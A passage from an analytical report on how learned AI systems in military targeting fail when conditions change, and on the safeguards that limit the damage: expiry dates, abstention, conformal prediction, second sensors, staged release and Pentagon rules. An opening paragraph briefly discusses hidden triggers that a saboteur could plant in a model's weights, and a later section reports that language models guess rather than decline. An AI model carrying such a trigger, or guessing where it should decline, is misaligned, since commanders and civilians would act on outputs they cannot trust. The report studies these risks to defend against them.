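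Rosen and Anderson-Samways call such failures "qualitatively distinct from conventional software defects". They report that researchers have seen the underlying behaviour in experiments, but describe the military consequences as plausible rather than observed. The distinction is less sharp than they suggest, because a saboteur can also hide a trigger in ordinary code, and a badly chosen goal can also distort the work of a human staff. The bigger difference is that a reviewer can search code for a trigger line by line, but has no equally dependable way to search a model's weights.

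### Corrections and their side effects

Once engineers had traced the failure at Dhahran to one conversion in Patriot's software, they could correct the conversion and explain why the correction worked. Developers whose image recogniser fails in snow can add snowy pictures to its training data and retrain it, perhaps overnight if they already have labelled pictures. Its score may rise, but they may not know whether it now relies on the launcher's shape or on some other feature of the new pictures. Jatho and Kroll note that training on one kind of image distortion can bring a model up to human performance on that distortion without helping it with any other.

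Retraining can also introduce errors in cases the system used to get right. Suppose an update raises a recogniser's score on 1,000 pictures from 900 to 920. It might have corrected 60 old mistakes and introduced 40 new ones. If most of the new mistakes involve one type of vehicle, a crew that had learned to trust the recogniser on that type is now worse off. In 2021, Sijie Yan and colleagues found that such "negative flips" occur even when the new model is better overall.

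Corrections to hand-written programs can also cause trouble, as the incomplete update to Patriot's clock software did. But programmers can usually trace which parts use the code they changed and concentrate their tests there. This is harder with learned systems because "changing anything changes everything", as D. Sculley and colleagues at Google wrote in 2015.

Frequent updates to learned systems are expensive to test. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the Air Force's existing test procedures do not carry over directly to AI, although its testers already have something to build on.

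### Do the old lessons carry over?

Hawley rejects the idea that new technology makes old experience irrelevant, which he summarises as "We're better now, and that old stuff doesn't apply." He thinks the technology may be the easiest part to improve, and that preparing people and organisations to supervise it is harder.

Hawley's best evidence is a paper he wrote in 1992 on automation in air defence. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. Hawley claims only that specialists can predict the kinds of error very well, but not their number or timing. The published version dates from 2005, so outsiders can't easily check how specific the 1992 predictions were.

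If Hawley is right, crews using learned aids will make the same mistakes as Patriot crews, and good training will reduce those mistakes whatever the technology. Experiments on automation bias support the first prediction, as do reports that staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence. There is less evidence on training, and most of it comes from simulations.

### Are learned failures harder to foresee?

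Cummings argues that learned perception adds a problem of its own because these systems lack contextual reasoning, which matters most when uncertainty grows quickly. She also argues that an impressive demonstration is no substitute for testing. In *AI Deployment Lessons Learned* (2024), her slides for a talk, she warns that "failure modes can be surprising" and that maintaining an AI system matters as much as creating it. According to *Assured autonomy* (2025), she wants to prohibit the use of generative AI, which produces text or pictures, to control or guide any weapon until researchers can model and predict its false outputs.

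In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she also argues that automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors rather than simply removing human error. One of her examples is a driverless Waymo car that stopped in a San Francisco street and held up traffic because a back door wasn't completely closed. This looks more like the result of a hand-written rule than a failure of learned perception, so it supports her point about programmers better than her point about learning.

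If she is right, learned systems will pass their tests and then fail in ways the testers had not listed. The Air Force's missile recogniser is one example. Research on learned agents, programs that choose a series of actions, also supports her view. In 2018 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that random testing can miss an agent's worst failures entirely, sometimes even when the testing uses as much computing as the training did. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) cites their work as evidence that training an agent in noisy conditions doesn't remove all of its catastrophic failures.

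Older automated systems can lack context too. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles after its satellites detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. A modern language model might well produce the same objection, since people have written about the incident many times. An equally strange situation that nobody has written about would be a harder test.

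Browne and Bailey's claim that mechanical systems fail predictably is truer of worn parts than of design faults. Nobody at Newport predicted that the Mark 14 torpedo would run too deep. To find out how much harder it is to foresee the failures of learned systems, researchers could compare how both kinds of system failed in service with the failures their testers had listed beforehand, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

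Cummings and Hawley disagree less than this might suggest. Hawley mainly predicts what people will do with a machine, while Cummings predicts what the machine will get wrong, so both can be right about the same accident. Cummings flew fighters when computers were first taking over parts of the job, and in Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026) she wants designers of autonomous systems to learn from aviation's mistakes.

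One flight test supports both Cummings and Hawley. A DARPA program easily beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights. When engineers put it in a real aircraft with a safety pilot, the pilots switched it off over many of the unusual moves that had impressed the engineers in simulation, as Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security recounts in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. As Cummings would expect, the simulation was a poor guide to the flight. This was partly because developers had not involved the pilots early enough, which fits Hawley's view.

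### Can learned systems notice changes that people miss?

Supporters answer that the alternative to a learned aid is often an overloaded staff with an old database. A learned aid can search more pictures, messages and radar data than people can, and developers can retrain it when conditions change. The ICRC reports the argument that faster and wider analysis could help commanders meet their legal duty to consider all available information. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry about these systems but accept that they can process information faster and on a larger scale than human analysts.

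Jack Shanahan, Maven's first head, supports military AI on the condition that it is updated quickly enough, which he says may mean "in hours and days, not months and years" during a war. Without such updates, he warns, the AI will become outdated and the enemy will corrupt it, leaving its users worse off than if they had no AI. The Air Force used to upgrade some software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. Shanahan has no firm answer for how to test daily updates during a war, though he suggests that qualified people in each unit could do some of the testing. He also warns that competition with China could lead the Pentagon to cut testing short.

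Hawley complains that the Pentagon leaves most testing until a design is nearly complete, when there is rarely time or money to change it. Like Shanahan, he wants testing to influence the design throughout, though Shanahan is much more hopeful about the result.

If the supporters are right, staffs with learned aids should notice real changes sooner than staffs without them, and the advantage should shrink when updates stop. Maven detected a person whom every human screener had missed, which supports part of this. But finding an object in a new picture is easier than recognising that an old belief is wrong. Maven recommended the Minab school under its old label, and the language models in WARBENCH often overlooked conflicts between reports. So far, there is better evidence that learned aids help people see more than that they help people realise their assumptions are out of date.

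### A flaw that repeats across a fleet

Scharre assesses operational risk by the damage a faulty weapon can do before somebody stops it. That damage depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast and how far it can attack, how much ammunition it carries and how long people take to intervene. A software flaw in one system is usually present in identical systems, so commanders also have to count every copy in use.

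Weapons that use the same device to home in on enemy radars can differ in how much harm the device's mistakes could do. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target, so it can hit a friendly radar by mistake only if one comes into view in that time. An Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, which gives it far more chance of finding a friendly radar and mistaking it for an enemy one, but it can still destroy only one radar. A hypothetical drone that carried several missiles and needed no human approval could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

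Suppose 50 such drones carry four missiles each and all have the same flaw. If nobody can reach them, they could make 200 wrong attacks. If a person has to approve each shot, the fleet fires one missile a minute, and commanders take 15 minutes to realise what is happening, the drones will make about 15 wrong attacks. Approval gives people a way to stop the rest, though it doesn't prevent the first mistake here, as Scharre accepts. If people approve every shot and never learn what the missiles hit, the total is again 200 wrong attacks.

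Scharre adds that human mistakes tend to be idiosyncratic. One person can cause a disaster, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. That is true when people judge for themselves from different information, but less so when they share an order, a database or a habit of trusting the computer. American bomber crews over Normandy, for example, repeated one man's accidental bomb release within moments.

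Scharre also says that people kept the Patriot shootdowns from becoming a series, and that a fully autonomous version might have repeated the Tornado error many times. This is plausible, but human intervention was only partly successful, because the standby arrangement that commanders introduced after the Tornado was shot down helped cause the loss of the F/A-18 eleven days later.

The argument applies whether a person or a training program produced the flaw. Developers of learned systems have one extra option. They can train several versions and put different ones in different weapons, but versions trained on the same desert photographs might still all fail in snow.

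### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. The emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered its indicator light. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this happened in 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

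Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody expects and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Designers can't list all the dangerous combinations, because a plant with 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible sets of three.

The theory fits the loss of the F/A-18 well, because radar interference, the automatic mode and an ambiguous order combined within a very short time. It fits Dhahran and the Mark 14 poorly, because each of those faults could cause harm on its own and people had weeks or months to act.

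Normal accident theory also poorly explains a recogniser's failure in snow, because one component is enough to produce the wrong answer. The theory becomes useful when other programs rely on that answer. If a recogniser labels a lorry as a launcher, a second program plans an attack and a third chooses the weapon, an officer may see only the finished plan. The ICRC warns of such "cascading errors". Whether they lead to an accident depends largely on whether anyone checks the intermediate steps, and those steps can also go unchecked when an army uses hand-written software. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* similarly argues that autonomous weapons increase the danger of normal accidents because the potential harm is greater, not because the weapons fail in new ways.

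Perrow's theory is hard to refute, which is a weakness. Any accident seems to confirm it, and a long period without one may only mean that too little time has passed. Since the 1970s, airliners have become more complex and more automated, while fatal accidents per flight have fallen a great deal. This shows that accident rates can vary greatly even if accidents are inevitable, as Perrow claims.

### The high-reliability reply

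Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous, complex systems with few serious accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call them high-reliability organisations. Hawley's examples include aircraft carrier flight decks. Staff in these organisations treat small errors as warnings, resist simple explanations and, in a crisis, let the person who knows most about the problem decide, regardless of rank.

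This is more useful advice than "accidents will happen", but the evidence for it has gaps. Researchers chose many of these organisations because they already had good records, so it is hard to show that the habits produced the records. In 1993 Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, found many close calls, and sided mostly with Perrow. The habits are also hard to spread. Hawley notes that several high-reliability organisations had to create separate subcultures, which often put them at odds with their parent organisations. USS *Gettysburg* was escorting an aircraft carrier when it shot down one of the carrier's jets.

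Hawley wants crews to build trust gradually, situation by situation, as they learn where a system goes wrong. This suits older automation that changes slowly, because crews can spend years learning its faults. It is much harder if developers replace the model every week. An operator who sees an error only about once in 50 shifts, as in the earlier example, would usually get a new model before she saw the old one fail, and what she had learned about earlier versions might no longer apply. Shanahan considers frequent updates essential in wartime, but they would make it harder for crews to gain the experience Hawley thinks they need.

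## Which safeguards limit the damage when conditions change?

No update cycle is fast enough to keep an aid right all the time, so armed forces also need safeguards that limit the harm it does while it is wrong. Such a safeguard must reduce how often the aid is used, how often it errs or how long its errors go undetected. Most of the evidence on safeguards comes from laboratories, exercises and calculations, not from combat.

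### Limits and expiry dates

The simplest safeguard is to use an aid only in conditions like those its makers tested. For example, a commander might allow staff to use a target recogniser only to identify armoured vehicles, in daylight, over one stretch of desert, until the end of the week. CSET recommends that commanders decide the time, place and context in which their staff may use a decision support system, and prepare them to change its settings as conditions change. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies a similar idea to weapons. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended, or else stop or get input from an operator.

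Limits on time and place are more dependable than limits on the type of target. A weapon needs only a clock and its own position to stay within a set time and place, although an enemy can jam or fake the satellite signals that supply the position. A limit on target type works only if the weapon identifies the target correctly. Limiting Patriot to ballistic missiles didn't protect the US Navy pilot it killed in 2003, because the system had wrongly reported a ballistic missile.

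An expiry date makes a record or model unusable after a certain day unless somebody rechecks it. Without one, a record usually stays in use until somebody changes it. The school in Minab stayed on the target list because nobody had changed its record.

An expiry period for records that is sensible in peacetime can be far too long once fighting starts. If a share *r* of sites changes use each year, and commanders will accept a share *x* of outdated records, the longest safe interval between checks is −ln(1 − *x*)/*r* years. If 0.5 per cent of sites change use each year and commanders accept 1 per cent outdated records, the interval is two years. If war displaces so many people that 10 per cent of sites change use each month, it falls to three days.

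Expiry dates also create work. A two-year limit on a list of 10,000 records means about 20 checks every working day. If analysts fall behind, commanders lose valid targets, and somebody will be tempted to extend the dates in bulk. In Minab, repeated reviews left the record unchanged, so an expiry date might only have led to another review like them. Expiry dates would work better if each renewal required a picture taken since the last renewal. Nobody seems to have published a trial of expiry dates on a target list.

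### Unfamiliar inputs and the option to abstain

A program can also check whether each new picture resembles its training data, and give no answer if it doesn't. The oldest method uses low confidence as a sign that a picture is unfamiliar. Other methods measure how far the network's internal description of the new picture is from those of the training pictures.

Suppose a recogniser gets 95 per cent of familiar pictures right and 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Out of 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar pictures, it gets 105 wrong. If a detector catches 60 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the familiar ones, a person checks 105 pictures and the recogniser makes about 67 mistakes on the rest, which is a useful gain for a modest amount of work. But if it snows everywhere and all 1,000 pictures become unfamiliar, the same detector sends 600 pictures to a person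 who expected about 100, and the recogniser still gets 240 of the remaining 400 wrong.

Real detectors often miss subtle changes. OpenOOD v1.5, a set of tests that Jingyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, includes pictures of unfamiliar objects that look much like familiar ones. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, the better detectors picked out the unfamiliar one roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

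In 2025 Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued that many of these detectors don't test whether an input is unlike the training data. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane has some feature that separates the two. It may also give a low confidence score to an ordinary animal that looks a bit like both. Li and her colleagues found that larger models and more training data did not remove the problem. Detectors of this kind also can't identify concept drift, because the input itself still looks familiar, as a captured tank does.

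Detecting that a recogniser is doing worse on a batch of pictures is easier than picking out its individual errors. In 2025, Angéline Pouget and colleagues published a "suitability filter", which compares a network's outputs on new, unlabelled pictures with its outputs on a labelled test set and estimates whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. It worked well under covariate shift, including on the WILDS satellite pictures. An army could use such a filter to decide when to withdraw a recogniser. However, the filter needs enough pictures to make the comparison, and the recogniser keeps making mistakes while they are collected.

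Language models decline to answer less often than they should. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 of them in 2025 on questions with no good answer, including some that relied on outdated information. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made the models 24 per cent worse, on average, at declining to answer. In the 2026 WARBENCH tests, models also wrote plans when key facts were missing.

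Part of the cause may be how developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses four points, the model should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent sure. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most tests reward guessing in this way, and that changing the scoring would help.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

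Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of one. For example, developers run an image-recognition program on pictures held back from training and use the results to choose a probability cut-off. The program then lists every label that meets the cut-off, which is set so that the list leaves out the right label only, say, 10 per cent of the time. That error rate holds only while new pictures resemble the held-back ones.

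Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published an adaptive version in 2021, which keeps adjusting as results come in. In a simplified form, the program updates the cut-off after each case:

*c*(next) = *c* + *γ*(*α* − *e*)

Here *α* is the error rate the developers will accept, *e* is 1 if the list left out the right label and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the step size. With *α* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.2, the cut-off rises by 2 percentage points after each success, which tends to shorten the list, and falls by 18 points after each error, which tends to lengthen it.

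Suppose snow starts to fall after the first of five pictures, all of which show a launcher:

| Picture | Cut-off | Launcher / lorry / tank | Labels listed | Right label included? | Next cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70 / 20 / 10 | Launcher | Yes | 42% |
| 2 | 42% | 30 / 60 / 10 | Lorry | No | 24% |
| 3 | 24% | 35 / 55 / 10 | Lorry, launcher | Yes | 26% |
| 4 | 26% | 20 / 65 / 15 | Lorry | No | 8% |
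| 5 | 8% | 25 / 60 / 15 | All three | Yes | 10% |

From the second picture on, the network wrongly ranks "lorry" first. By the fifth, the program lists every label. An officer can see from this list that the aid can no longer tell the types of vehicle apart, but can't use it to identify the vehicle.

The method is attractive mainly because its long-run error rate doesn't depend on how conditions change. Adding up the updates over *T* cases shows that the share of errors differs from *α* by (first cut-off − last cut-off)/(*γT*). The cut-off can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the program lists every label and above 1 it lists none. The difference is therefore at most (1 + *γ*)/(*γT*). In this example that is 0.6 percentage points after 1,000 cases but 30 points after 20, so the guarantee is weak in a short battle. It also covers only the average error rate, so a program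 could meet it by doing very well in the desert and very badly in towns.

The program can calculate *e* only if somebody tells it the right answer soon after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock-market volatility and election-night vote counts, where the right answer is known within a day or so. If a recogniser processes 50 pictures an hour and confirmation takes a day, it handles 1,200 pictures before the first correction.

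Combat feedback is also one-sided, because crews learn more about the objects they attack than about those they leave alone. If the aid labelled a launcher a lorry, the launcher may drive away without anyone recording an error. Worse, if staff treat the aid's own label as the truth, *e* is almost always 0, and the program shortens its list while the aid is failing. Test-time adaptation doesn't need labels, but it sometimes reinforces the network's mistakes.

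### A second sensor or model

Suppose two checks each miss an error with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*. The chance that both miss the same error is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). If each check misses 10 per cent of errors, together they miss 1 per cent when their misses are independent, 3.7 per cent when the correlation is 0.3, and 10 per cent when it is 1.

Programs written separately can still fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran a million test cases. Most versions were extremely reliable and six never failed, but at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, far more often than if their errors had been independent. In two of those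 cases, eight versions failed together. The programmers had probably found the same parts of the problem difficult. Different companies' language models also seem to make errors in the same places.

Sensors that work on different physical principles tend to be a better safeguard. Fog that blinds a camera hardly affects radar. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers directly checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles, found nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes. The check worked because it bypassed the computer that had shown the false attack.

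Requiring two sensors to agree before firing makes a system miss more real missiles. If each sensor independently detects 90 per cent of them, both detect only 81 per cent. An enemy could also prevent the system from firing at all by jamming one sensor. Commanders have to decide in advance how to treat a disagreement between sensors, and the right rule may differ between an airliner's route and a missile salvo.

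### Tests without a script

Scripted tests mostly reveal failures their designers have already thought of. Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a robot from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that was meant to detect approaching people. Engineers spent six days improving its software while US Marines walked around it. On the seventh day, they asked eight Marines to reach the robot without being noticed, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. This is a second-hand anecdote about one prototype, but it shows how easily opponents can find a gap when they have some freedom to choose their tactics.

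Organisers can also take away the opposing side's freedom to act. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping, and sank much of the US fleet in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers then restored the ships and restricted what his forces could do. They had some reason to do so, since thousands of people still had training to complete, but Van Riper complained that the exercise had become scripted.

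Unscripted tests are good at finding faults but poor at measuring how common they are. If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 1,000, they need 3,000 trials without a failure in each set of conditions. At 100 trials a day this takes a month, which is longer than the two weeks or so that Daniel Patt estimated a new weapon is at its best.

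Browne and Bailey propose that an AI system pass five checks before it is fielded, covering its goals, test evidence, oversight, data and users. These checks would supplement the Pentagon's usual nine-point scale of technical readiness. Browne and Bailey accept that a system may need thousands of simulated missions, and that this slows deployment. There are no results yet to show whether the checks would have caught failures that the existing scale missed.

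### Starting slowly

Releasing a system in stages gives people time to find a fault before it does much harm. After its faulty update of July 2024, CrowdStrike said it would release updates in stages, beginning with a small group of machines. An army could do the same with a new recogniser by giving it to one unit and checking the results before giving it to others.

Checking a new version's first ten cases catches large faults much better than small ones. If the version gets 20 per cent of cases wrong, those ten have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one error. If it gets 2 per cent wrong, the chance is 18 per cent.

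Staff can also check a random sample of targets before anybody fires. If 34 records in a list of 1,000 are outdated, a thorough review of 50 has a better than 80 per cent chance of finding at least one, which would be a reason to delay strikes on the other 950. In the war with Iran, the first day moved so quickly that early results had little chance to influence later strikes.

Early results can also mislead. A satellite picture taken after a strike shows whether the weapon hit its coordinates, but seldom shows who was inside the building. Commanders who slow down may also lose surprise, and a mobile launcher that survives the first day will probably have moved by the second.

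### Ukraine's update race

The war in Ukraine shows the value of fast updates. Early in the war, Russia jammed Starlink, the SpaceX satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces relied on. Dave Tremper, a Pentagon official responsible for electronic warfare, said in April 2022 that SpaceX had changed its software by the day after reports of the jamming appeared, and that the jamming then stopped working. He said the American military's process was much slower.

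Depending on one company's software is also risky. On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, and a Ukrainian drone commander said it was down along the entire front. The company blamed a failure of internal software but did not say at the time whether an update had caused it.

Ukraine's Delta software, which shows commanders where friendly and enemy forces are, also developed through constant changes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* traces it to a digital map that volunteers began in 2016. Developers then added functions as frontline units asked for them, including one that tells friend from foe and another that uses AI to analyse live video. The study estimates that Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone. No central office could foresee what each type would need, so close contact between users and programmers was an advantage. But a mistake in a shared friend-or-foe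 function could mislead every unit that relies on it.

Suppose a drone's guidance succeeds 80 per cent of the time when new and loses 5 percentage points a week as the enemy adapts. It averages 60 per cent if updated every eight weeks and 75 per cent if updated every two. Now suppose the faster schedule leaves so little time for testing that one update in ten is faulty, and the drone succeeds only 20 per cent of the time for a week until crews go back to the old version. The faster schedule still averages about 72 per cent, well above the 60 per cent of the slower one.

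That conclusion depends on how much harm a failure does. A drone that loses its target usually wastes one cheap drone. If the faulty update made an air-defence system mistake friendly aircraft for missiles, a week would be far too long, and a higher average success rate would not make up for the error. Ukraine's experience therefore strongly supports fast updates to navigation and jamming resistance, but gives weaker support for fast updates to the software that decides what to attack.

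### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09 contains many of these safeguards. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, retest it after changes, and confirm that its developers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Before fielding it, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in the environment, the data and how people use the weapon. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures later differ substantially from those in the original approval.

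The directive also has large gaps. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review, provided they fire at objects rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt despite its record in 2003, though the testing rules would still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The directive covers weapon systems, not software that only advises, so it probably doesn't cover a program such as Maven when it recommends targets to staff.

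CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select and attack targets without further human action. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead. Even CSIS's definition would not cover a program whose recommendations need a person's approval, if that person approves them in only 20 seconds.

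On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to current policy. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is a demanding standard, but the memorandum gives no figure for how much performance a system may lose. It also requires standard testing methods within 120 days, and says that no company may, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially modify an AI system that forces depend on. This rule would help prevent an aid from changing without its users noticing.

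Other 2026 changes favour speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September memo on weapons against drones. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that the Defense Secretary reissued it in November. Under the memo, officials are to grant temporary approvals while the paperwork continues if tests suggest low or manageable risk. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids duplicated work, but somebody still has to notice when the enemy's drones or the friendly air traffic change around an unchanged system.

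The Pentagon's new software rules keep a check on fast updates by treating AI-written code as unverified and requiring a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A Senate bill, however, would weaken the independence of testing by letting a proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems run its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testing would probably be faster, but the Mark 14 torpedo shows the risk of having the same organization develop and test a weapon, as the Navy's torpedo station at Newport did.

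Rules also need people to carry them out. GAO asked officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the department's guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so these answers may not mean that the systems will go unmonitored. But the division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

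CSET's other recommendations would address some of these weaknesses. It wants formal qualifications for operators whose work involves lethal force, regular recertification of units, an officer responsible for AI in each unit, and records of system flaws and users' mistakes. The records may matter most, because without them nobody can estimate an aid's error rate or supply the feedback that adaptive methods need. CSET bases these proposals on analysis and existing military safety programmes, not on trials with AI.

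International rules offer little extra protection so far. The United States and Russia had several safeguards deleted from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons, according to a Washington Post report relayed in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. The deleted safeguards included human verification of targets chosen by AI and a requirement that systems operate predictably and reliably.

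### When caution costs lives

CSIS argues that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia already uses fully autonomous drones in Ukraine and learns from every engagement. The Pentagon similarly says in its revised targeting doctrine that faster warfare and adversaries' own advances may require "completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal problems in the doctrine, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

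Delay does have victims, even if they are harder to identify than those of a mistaken attack. Suppose a new weapon against drones would save one life every ten days. Testing it for another 30 days would then lead to three deaths. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests would find a fault that would otherwise bring down a transport aircraft with 100 people on board, they would save five lives on average and justify the delay. If the only friendly aircraft nearby carry two people, the tests would save an average of 0.1 lives, which is too few to justify it.

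The same weapon might therefore go into service immediately at a remote outpost but a month later at a base beside a busy airfield. A temporary approval that strictly limits where the weapon can be used would allow this, and crews at the outpost could collect some of the missing evidence. CSIS's proposal is closer to this than its warning about caution suggests, since it calls for experiments in American training areas, with systematic evaluation of where systems fail.

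The need for speed is a much weaker excuse for skipping precautions that take little time or that staff could take before a war. The crew at Dhahran could have restarted its Patriot system in under two minutes, and correcting the Minab school's record in 2019 would not have delayed any attacks in 2026.
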